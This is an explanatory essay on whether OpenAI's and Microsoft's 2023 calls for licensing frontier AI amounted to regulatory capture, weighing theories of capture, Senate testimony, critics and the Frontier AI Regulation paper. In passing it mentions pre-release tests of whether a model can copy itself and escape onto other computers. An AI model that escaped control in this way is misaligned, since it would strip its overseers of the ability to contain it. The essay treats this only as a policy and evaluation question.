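# Whether frontier AI developers' support for licensing was regulatory capture

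## What regulatory capture is and how the charge can be tested

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Microsoft soon made a similar proposal. Critics said the companies wanted rules that would keep rivals out. Defenders said the companies sincerely feared the technology. The dispute continues more than three years later, and it does not follow party lines. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called for regulation but warned against leaving it to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued in the conservative *Washington Examiner* that big business did not need to capture the rules because it had created them.

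Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. People who accuse AI companies of it often mean only part of this, usually that the companies would profit. Whether the accusation holds depends a good deal on which parts of the definition one requires.

### What a licence does

A licensing regime requires a government permit to train or release a model, and lets the government revoke that permit. The United States regulates medicines in much this way. A company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), at its own expense, that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. If the FDA does not act, the drug stays off the market.

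Other tools let the product go on sale. Under a disclosure duty alone, the drug company could start selling once it had published its trial results or given them to the agency. Under an audit, an outside inspector would check its laboratories and records against a standard. Liability applies after the company has sold the drug and a patient has been harmed, when a court decides who pays. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, lists voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting and audits as separate instruments. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds a government register of such models.

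Licensing demands more of the state than disclosure, registration or auditing, the other options compared in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same work, licensing needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who may hold a licence and standards for testing before release, all of which could take years to set up. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, sets out groundwork that governments should lay first.

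Licensing also shuts people out, which is why it raises suspicion of capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established drug companies can bear the cost of FDA approval far better than small innovators can, though he allows that such rules may do good on balance. A rule can protect both patients and incumbents, so showing that it protects incumbents doesn't prove that it fails patients.

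### Three accounts of capture

George Stigler made the classic argument for regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though he never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His reasoning starts from the state's power to compel, which companies lack. An industry could use that power to get cash, but cash attracts new firms, which then claim a share. A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

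Stigler's best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States and had not approved a new trunk line since it was created in 1938. He also used statistics to test his theory. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found that the limits were looser where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. He admitted that his results on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists were weaker.

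Stigler argued in 1975 that we should infer a law's real purpose from who gained and who lost by it. By that standard, if an AI licence kept newcomers away from the frontier, its backers would be guilty of capture, whatever they believed when they asked for it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation makes somebody better off, so winners are just as easy to find when a law is a good one.

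While reviewing proposed federal rules for the government in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle expected industry to fight the expensive ones, and was surprised to find that some companies were afraid of losing them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) attributes this to coalitions like the one behind bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists support because they think drinking is wrong and bootleggers support because the bans close their competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that durable rules of this sort need both groups, one to make the moral case and the other to supply the money.

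Yandle also said to look for the bootlegger's influence in the details of a rule. A bootlegger wants a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it. Other clues are stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. His main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states welcomed this, as did most environmental groups. Yandle's approach can show that part of a rule is unnecessary for its moral purpose but useful to a business, though not that the Baptists are wrong. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, but that comparison doesn't help establish how dangerous AI is.

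Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a far more demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and this account follows their definition. They complain that scholars and journalists see capture wherever an industry comes out ahead. Under their test, an accuser must define the public interest clearly enough that someone could show the definition to be mistaken, and must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser must also give evidence that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing a motive is not enough. Their definition covers statutes as well as agency decisions, so Carney's distinction between capturing a rule and creating it makes no difference here.

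This standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, an example Stigler himself used, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the airlines' intent and action hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false positives are the more common mistake. Looser standards produce higher counts. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases that fit patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 articles about four AI policy events. Such a count can show how common industry influence is, but Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence in each case that a policy changed and that the companies caused the change.

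The hardest of their requirements to meet for AI is probably the account of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from the statutes Congress has passed, which is little help when the law in dispute is only a proposal. The account matters because it determines whether capture is weak or strong. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence spoils some of a regulation's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better without the regulation or with a wholly new one. Suppose a licence shelters OpenAI from competition. If frontier models could cause a catastrophe and the licence makes one less likely, the capture is weak and the remedy is to fix the licence. If the danger is imaginary, the capture is strong and the licence should be scrapped. Those best placed to judge the danger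 include the people who would hold the licences. That fits the reasons *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives for thinking AI is prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

### Motive, design and outcome

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, asking for a rule that never passes is at most attempted capture, because no policy has shifted. Wei, Ezell and colleagues make the same distinction for AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and caution that accusations made while lawmakers are still arguing can be premature. An attempt is still evidence about the company that made it. A request can also affect policy without becoming law, for example if lawmakers spend a year on it and let a stricter bill die, but anyone who claims this happened should be able to name the stricter bill.

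Capture can also mean that companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One method is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Their example is the federal bank regulators who set aside state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. So a company that calls for licensing and later helps defeat a licensing proposal may not be building a regulatory moat (a legal burden that protects established firms because newcomers find it harder to bear), but it could still face a charge of corrosive capture.

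The charge is easier to assess as three separate questions about motive, design and outcome: why did the company back the rule, whom would the rule favour as drafted, and what did the company obtain? Often only some of the answers suggest capture. A licence that an executive proposes out of fear may still ruin every competitor, one proposed cynically may be badly needed by the public, and the company may obtain nothing in either case. Stigler infers motive from outcome, and much commentary on AI infers it from design. These inferences may be right, but they need evidence of their own.

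Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) recalls that in 2018, when Congress was turning its attention to social media, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg said he was open to regulation and remarked that a large company has the resources to comply with extra rules while a small one might struggle. His remark is useful evidence that the design of rules can favor large companies, because he was in a position to know. It is much weaker evidence of his motive, because someone who wanted rules for that reason would have a strong incentive not to mention it.

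### What would count as evidence

Citizens and lawmakers cannot wait for the gold standard, and Carpenter and Moss concede that most practical judgements will rest on inconclusive data. The sensible thing to do with inconclusive data is to ask how well each explanation predicted it. Call one explanation moat-seeking: the company backs regulation because regulation would hold rivals back. Call the other sincere concern: the company backs regulation because it thinks the technology dangerous. An observation is evidence for one over the other only if that one made the observation more likely. In symbols,

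posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | moat-seeking) / P(observation | sincere concern)

An executive's statement to Congress that AI is dangerous and needs rules is weak evidence either way, because sincere executives and moat-seekers are about equally likely to make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of moat-seeking companies and 20 per cent of sincere ones would praise a bill in public while working in private to weaken the parts that would bind them. Moat-seekers are then three times as likely to do this, so somebody who began at even odds would now put the chance of moat-seeking at 75 per cent. The observations also have to be reasonably independent of each other, so ten speeches from one press office provide little more evidence than one.

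The table shows what each explanation predicts about five kinds of conduct. A threshold is the level of computing power, cost, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or change it.

| Conduct | Moat-seeking predicts | Sincere concern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Thresholds that catch challengers and open-weight models, with easier terms for products already on the market | Thresholds that follow the danger, even when they catch the company's own models first |
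| Private lobbying | Private requests that move burdens onto rivals or off the company | The same requests in private as in public |
| Reactions to concrete bills | Support for bills that cost rivals more, opposition to bills that cost the company more | Support for workable bills even when the company would bear most of the cost |
| Costs accepted voluntarily | Few, or only those the company already bears and would like rivals to bear | Substantial ones, such as delaying a release, while rivals bear none |
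| Views held before there was a business to protect | Alarm that arrives along with the market lead | The same alarm, on record, years earlier |

Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others, and thresholds are often inconclusive. A company that wants small developers exempt may be acting in good faith, or it may be making a concession needed to get the law passed. Stigler noted that politics tends to favour small firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8 per cent. A frontier developer is also probably more worried about a well-funded competitor about to cross the threshold, which an exemption for start-ups would not help.

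Reactions to concrete bills tell us more, because a bill has details and a speech can do without them. Any bill has flaws, so a single objection proves little; a company that finds a fatal flaw in every binding bill is another matter. Even then, the moat theory doesn't automatically win. A moat-seeker *wants* costly rules, provided they cost rivals more, and ought to welcome some of those bills. Blanket opposition fits a different selfish motive, one that Carpenter and Moss illustrate with a letter of 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". A company after that kind of shield would call loudly for a regulator and then resist giving it any powers. (The letter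 shows what Olney expected. As Carpenter and Moss stress, it does not show that the Commission obliged.)

Costs that a company accepts before any law requires them are good evidence of sincerity, since they are harder to fake than words. But they can also improve the company's reputation or prepare for a later request that everybody else bear them, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Yandle observed that companies already using a technology, or holding the patent on it, have little reason to support rules that leave others free to find a cheaper one. Views that people held before they had a business interest can show that the business didn't produce their fear, but it may still have shaped the remedy they later supported.

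The same tests apply to those who allege capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these allegations, particularly when they come from companies whose own interests they seem to serve. Companies that would lose from licensing have as much reason to call it capture as its beneficiaries have to call it prudent.

### The mixed hypothesis

A company's support for licensing can be both sincere and self-interested, and for most companies it is probably some of each. In Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers, the people who backed a regulation on moral grounds were different from those who profited from it, though by 1999 he was describing bootleggers who presented themselves as Baptists. Both motives can exist within one AI company, or even one person. Founders may sincerely fear what they are making and also prefer the safety rules they already follow. This doesn't require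 anyone to lie, because people who have spent years building one kind of safety programme will tend to think it is the right kind.

A mixed hypothesis risks explaining anything, so it is useful only if it rules out some outcomes. This one predicts that a company will go on supporting regulation after the politics turn against it, whereas a company seeking only commercial advantage would do so only while the rules still promised an advantage. It also predicts that when the case for a provision is unclear, the company will repeatedly favour the side that suits its business, which should not happen if safety is its only concern. Testing either prediction requires cases in which safety and commercial advantage conflict, because every hypothesis predicts that the company will support a rule that serves both.

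## OpenAI's call for a licensing agency in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the prevailing approach to AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The hearing was friendly, to judge from the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), but senators and witnesses raised many of the objections that critics would make over the following months.

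### Altman's three-part plan

Altman suggested licensing in his opening statement. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power, then got him to agree that an agency should be able to revoke a licence. Altman gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to enforce safety standards. These would include tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

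This amounts to pre-release approval, a government power to stop a particular model from being released until it passes review. Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because it only informs the government that a model exists, while licensing lets the government block it. He also wanted a wide range of experts and organisations to help write and update the standards. This may be sensible when regulators know less than companies do, but it would probably let the companies help write the tests they have to pass.

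Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold would lie. Altman said that computing power was the easiest measure, though the figure might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by a model's capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below it would face lighter rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the risks of an agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He raised the moat objection himself, warning against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not.

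He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not meant for what models could do at the time, so GPT-4, the best model OpenAI then sold, would not have needed one. This looks like the grandfather clauses that Bruce Yandle said to watch for, except that a newcomer could also have built a model as capable as GPT-4 without a licence. The requirement would have applied to developers trying to go well beyond GPT-4, and OpenAI was likely to be among the first of them. Any protection the plan gave OpenAI would therefore have been against rivals trying to overtake it.

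The tests Altman recommended were close to what OpenAI already did. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, partly with outside experts, and had let the Alignment Research Center check whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. This similarity is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI would want rivals to run the same tests whether it was trying to limit competition or thought the tests were worth doing.

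Altman rejected a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Marcus and some 27,000 others had called for in an open letter. He said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of delay. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so a pause would have barely disrupted its work while keeping rivals from overtaking it. That ought to have appealed to him whether he wanted to protect OpenAI from competition or was badly frightened of the next model. His refusal is a little surprising on either theory, so it barely favours one over the other.

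Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to send recommendations. Scholars of regulatory capture often worry about companies proposing their own regulators, though Altman made his offer in response to Kennedy's question.

### How Marcus and Montgomery differed

| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
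| What brings a system under the rules | Its capabilities, or the computing power used to train it | Wide release, for instance to 100 million people | Use in a high-risk setting, such as elections |
| Main requirement | A licence, capability tests and outside audits | A safety case reviewed by independent scientists, as for a new drug | Disclosure, and impact assessments by the company |
| New agency | Yes | Yes, with the power to recall products | No, though she later accepted that Congress might need one |
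| Systems already on sale | Outside the licence | Covered if enough people use them | Covered in high-risk uses |

Altman and Marcus both wanted an agency, but their plans differed considerably. Marcus's review would have applied to popular chatbots straight away. He also criticized OpenAI harshly, saying it had promised to be free of financial pressure but had ended up largely beholden to Microsoft. Yet he told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. Marcus had little reason to flatter Altman, so his impression is some evidence that the fear was sincere, though it is weak by itself and doesn't show whether the licence was well designed.

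Montgomery wanted what IBM called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Under questioning from Graham, she opposed a new agency and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Her position is hard to square with the simplest moat theory, since IBM was older and far larger than OpenAI and could easily have afforded to comply. But IBM sold AI tools to businesses and was not a leader in the race to build the most capable general-purpose model, so licensing frontier models offered it little protection. Each company recommended rules that suited its own position, which is roughly what one would expect if both belief and self-interest influenced the recommendations.

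In reply to Welch, Marcus warned of regulatory capture. He feared that the government might appear to act but change little, except to impose a burden that small companies could not bear. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually ended up controlled by the interests they were supposed to regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Altman accepted the principle but did not campaign for it. He thought people could already sue, agreed that clearer laws would be good, and did not claim protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Hawley's proposal would have exposed OpenAI to claims over products it was already selling, which the licence would not have covered.

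The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise. He closed by saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules but then dislike every actual rule, and that he sensed genuine willingness in this case.

### The proposal for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a plan for governing the far more powerful systems they expected later. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment.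 Companies could first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The founders wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could bring these companies into a joint project, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. In an ordinary industry, an agreement among the leading companies to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel. It may also be a good idea if superintelligence is as dangerous as the founders thought. The limit would restrain the leader first, because companies further behind could keep catching up, though they could not leap ahead.

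The founders wrote in the post that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies and thought society's likely approaches to them appropriate. Together with Altman's answer to Hirono, this means that OpenAI was asking for strict regulation of products that nobody yet sold. OpenAI gave up little by making this request in 2023. Its support for regulation would be better tested when it had such a product and a government tried to regulate it.

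### The critics

The word "moat" entered the argument through a Google researcher's leaked memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published twelve days before the hearing in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the researcher as the engineer Luke Sernau. Sernau argued that open-source developers were overtaking both companies. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March, volunteers had improved it within weeks by training a small set of additional numbers instead of the whole model. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. In one comparison with ChatGPT, people preferred a free model or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

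The memo contains no evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. People connected it with Altman's testimony, presumably because a company that cannot keep competitors out with better technology might try to do it with a law. But Sernau gave Google the opposite advice, which was to publish the weights of its smaller models and lead the open-source community. He was also one employee, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with him, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in an interview quoted by TechYes. At the hearing, Altman said that only a small number of companies would be able to train true frontier models, because of the resources required. If he meant it, he thought OpenAI was already protected from most competitors and had less need of a law to keep them out.

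Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge of capture most bluntly. Three weeks after the hearing, he applied Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). The Baptists were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open source. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the financial crisis, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the largest banks grew even larger. He said in a podcast that July that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", as reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023). His firm declined to say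 which companies he meant.

Andreessen also thought the danger was not real. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error, because software is not alive and has no goals. He also complained that believers offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how we would know we were entering a danger zone. The complaint about testability is fair, and the capability tests Altman had proposed to Kennedy partly answered it. Such a test can show whether a model is able to copy itself onto another computer, regardless of whether the model is alive.

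Andreessen's bootlegger argument is weaker than Yandle's because Andreessen did not examine the details of any proposal. Altman had at least said that start-ups and open source should be exempt, and Andreessen did not discuss this exemption, even to argue that it was worthless. He also had his own interests. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures cited by TIME, and he sat on the board of Meta, whose model was the basis for much of the open-source work that Sernau described. The firm has since cited the bootlegger argument as the reason for its political programme.

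Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, made a more careful version of the case later in 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he accepted that some people sincerely feared AI. He also said that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with open-source software, had an incentive to stoke fear to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he told the Australian Financial Review that licensing was a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

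Ng also objected to the proposal's design, separately from his suspicion of the motive. He argued that regulating large AI models is like regulating powerful electric motors. A big motor can do more damage than a small one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a weapon, so governments should regulate the device and the weapon. He did want stricter rules for companies that reach more people, such as one whose chatbot has 100 million users. Ng, like Marcus, would therefore have put obligations on OpenAI's existing product that Altman's licence would not.

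Ng tried to show with arithmetic that extinction was not a serious risk. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over the next century, the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it could then succeed at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together,

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

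He offered this as an illustration and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The result is very sensitive to them. If each step were ten times as likely, the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. The second step is probably the shakiest, because AI systems built by similar methods may share the same flaw, in which case the systems meant to raise the alarm would fail along with the one that has gone wrong.

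In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. He considered the fear of extinction misplaced and warned that a few companies would control AI if their campaign succeeded. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models and stood to lose a good deal from any rule against doing so.

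Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He said that work on the risks of superintelligence should begin well before the systems existed, because the eve of the danger would be too late. This reasonably answers the claim that the risk is invented, but it only partly answers the charge of capture, since a correct warning can still be profitable for whoever gives it. Hassabis could have made a stronger case by noting that Google had told the US Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred to divide oversight of AI among existing agencies. Google therefore disagreed with OpenAI on the central point of Altman's plan, though LeCun had treated the companies as a single lobby.

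Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, had no AI product to sell. She told The Verge after the hearing that licensing could become a box-ticking exercise, in which companies would say that they were licensed and understood the harms, carry on as before and face no real liability when their systems went wrong. A licence keeps out competitors only if it is hard to get, but West feared one that would be easy to get and useful mainly as something to show to a judge or a reporter. Richard Olney had recommended much the same kind of supervision to his railroad client in 1892. Altman had not asked for a licence to protect anyone from lawsuits, so West's concern was about what such schemes tend to become.

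Her objection and Marcus's warning about small companies both hold even if AI is dangerous, and both are reasons to write a better law. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun would have opposed even a well-written licensing law for frontier AI, because they did not believe in the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Critics often combined objections to the design of licensing with doubts about the catastrophe, but the two arguments need different evidence.

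### The defence

People who had no frontier model to sell also supported licensing. Marcus was one, though he had founded AI companies. In October 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring, and Yoshua Bengio published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with colleagues. They wrote that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. One co-author was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Ng had cited Kahneman's work on how people overestimate vivid dangers to argue against the fear of extinction.

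Their support shows that a person can want licences without wanting protection from competitors, so Altman's request is only weak evidence against him. It doesn't clear him either, because Yandle's "bootleggers", who profit from regulation, also rely on sincere allies. Comparing what each side asked for is more useful. Marcus wanted the agency to cover existing products and have the power to recall them. Bengio and his colleagues also wanted developers to be legally liable for certain harms and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Altman's plan was less costly to OpenAI on each of these points. Self-interest would have favoured that, though it need not have been deliberate.

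Altman expressed fear of AI before OpenAI was founded. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal read the sentence out at the hearing and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs, and said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman didn't take up the subject of extinction when Blumenthal quoted him on it, which counts against the claim that he was using it to frighten Congress into action.

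In a second post, in March 2015, Altman called on governments to regulate the development of such machines. He wanted them to watch for groups building one, have companies periodically show regulators their capabilities, and require safeguards during development. OpenAI did not exist until that December, so the crudest version of the charge, that he made up the danger to protect his product, is wrong. But in the same post he hoped that regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. Anyone who thinks like that and then starts an AI company is likely to count it among the good guys and, in good faith, draw up rules that favor it.

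His emails from the same year support the same reading. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and that the project he had in mind would aggressively support all regulation. The exchange became public through Musk's litigation against OpenAI. Private statements usually deserve more weight than public ones because the writer has less reason to perform, but here Altman was pitching a project to a wealthy man who had already publicly called for oversight of AI. OpenAI's private lobbying of officials in Brussels over the EU's AI Act is a better test. The email also shows that rivalry with Google was present from the beginning, alongside the fear of AI.

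When Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". In a podcast interview in late 2024, he said that he had a sliver of equity through an old Y Combinator fund and had sold another stake held through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. His answer to Kennedy therefore left out an indirect interest, though by his account it was tiny, and it seems an unlikely reason to seek a federal licensing regime. His lack of direct equity doesn't prove that he was disinterested, however. People who run companies want them to win for many reasons besides money, and OpenAI had investors who did expect a return. Altman assured the Senate in writing that binding commitments capped their profits and that a nonprofit controlled the business. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit in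 formal control but removed the profit caps.

The last part of the defence is the exemption for small developers, which was a real concession to start-ups that wanted to build on existing technology or match it. But open-source developers could not be sure that it would last. Altman had said that a computing threshold might have to fall, and OpenAI observed in its post on superintelligence that the cost of building such systems was going down every year. If Sernau was right about how fast the volunteers were catching up, they would soon have needed licences, at about the time they became serious competitors. They would also have found it harder to comply if they lost a licence. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Someone worried about biological weapons and someone worried about OpenAI's market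 share would both see this as a good reason to make open-weight developers get a licence.

The exemption could also grow. In a later post, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asked for minimal additional regulation of models at "around today's capability levels", which by then were well above those of GPT-4. By 2025 Altman was arguing against requiring government approval before release. OpenAI may have learned from experience that such models were safer than it had feared. But a threshold that keeps rising to stay just above the models on sale will never apply to anyone, and Altman gave no figure that would have fixed it, either at the hearing or in the May 2023 post. Microsoft gave more detail in a blueprint it published later that month.

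## How the proposed licences would have worked, and whom they would have burdened

Nine days after Altman testified, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed his call for a licensing agency in *Governing AI* (2023) and added much of the detail that Altman had left out. Two more designs followed that year, one in a policy paper whose authors included employees of several AI companies and one from the senators who had run the May hearing. All three were less detailed than a bill, but they differed enough to show which parts of a licence would have burdened whom.

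### Microsoft's licences for models and data centres

Smith wanted different rules for different layers of the industry. Companies that build applications would answer mainly to existing law. A bank, for example, may not discriminate when it grants mortgages, whether or not it uses AI. Developers would need a licence to train or deploy "highly capable" models, and the operators of the data centres where those models ran would also need a licence.

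To get a model licence, a developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test the model extensively before release. The developer would also have to monitor the model afterwards. A new agency would run the scheme and could presumably refuse permission for either training or deployment.

Data-centre operators would have to show that their sites were secure against hackers and intruders, and perhaps that they complied with export controls. Smith also borrowed banking's "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. In sensitive cases the cloud operator would check who was using a model, and it might also have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. This is a sensible way to enforce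 a licence, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which have to be housed in data centres.

Smith's plan would also have put Microsoft in the odd position of checking up on cloud customers, some of which competed with OpenAI. Microsoft had built OpenAI's supercomputer in Iowa, which had more than 10,000 advanced chips, and it sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud. Smith partly answered this objection by saying that developers could choose among several licensed operators or build licensed data centres of their own. Start-ups without the money to build would have gone on renting from the big cloud companies. The data-centre licence would probably have done most harm to small cloud providers, which would have had to meet the same security standards with fewer customers to share the cost.

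Smith gave no figure for the threshold. He wanted it to cover only the few models at the frontier, measured by computing power at first and then, "in short order", by capabilities. He promised that Microsoft would share its specialised knowledge to help governments set the threshold and the licence requirements, so a company that expected to hold a licence would have been helping to decide which others needed one.

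The plan would have burdened open-weight developers most. Smith wanted highly capable models to run in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't guarantee either. He didn't propose to ban open-weight models, and his threshold would have exempted those that existed in 2023, but any that later crossed it could not have complied.

Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, called this a "classic regulatory capture approach" in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He said that Microsoft had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. IBM had its own interest in making this criticism, since it had backed open-source software since the 1990s. Padilla's account of Microsoft's past is still relevant to its motive, but it doesn't answer Smith's security argument that anyone with access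 to a model's weights can trivially move them from one country to another.

### The case made in *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had 24 authors. The first-listed author was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Eight authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, a research lab set up by the AI company Cohere. The paper carries a note that its authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse all of it.

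The paper bases its case for licensing on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks and copying. A regulator that can only fine a company afterwards may therefore act too late.

They distinguished a licence to deploy a model, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, which is closer to the special certificate that American law requires for experimental aircraft. They thought a development licence might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, or its developer could use it internally and never release it. Such a licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began.

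The paper's support for licensing was more hesitant than critics of licensing tended to assume. It called for licences only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. It recommended that governments begin with safety standards and better information. Developers would assess their own models, and outside experts would check the results. If the risks were severe and nobody could confidently reduce them, the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. The paper took no position on which agency should be in charge.

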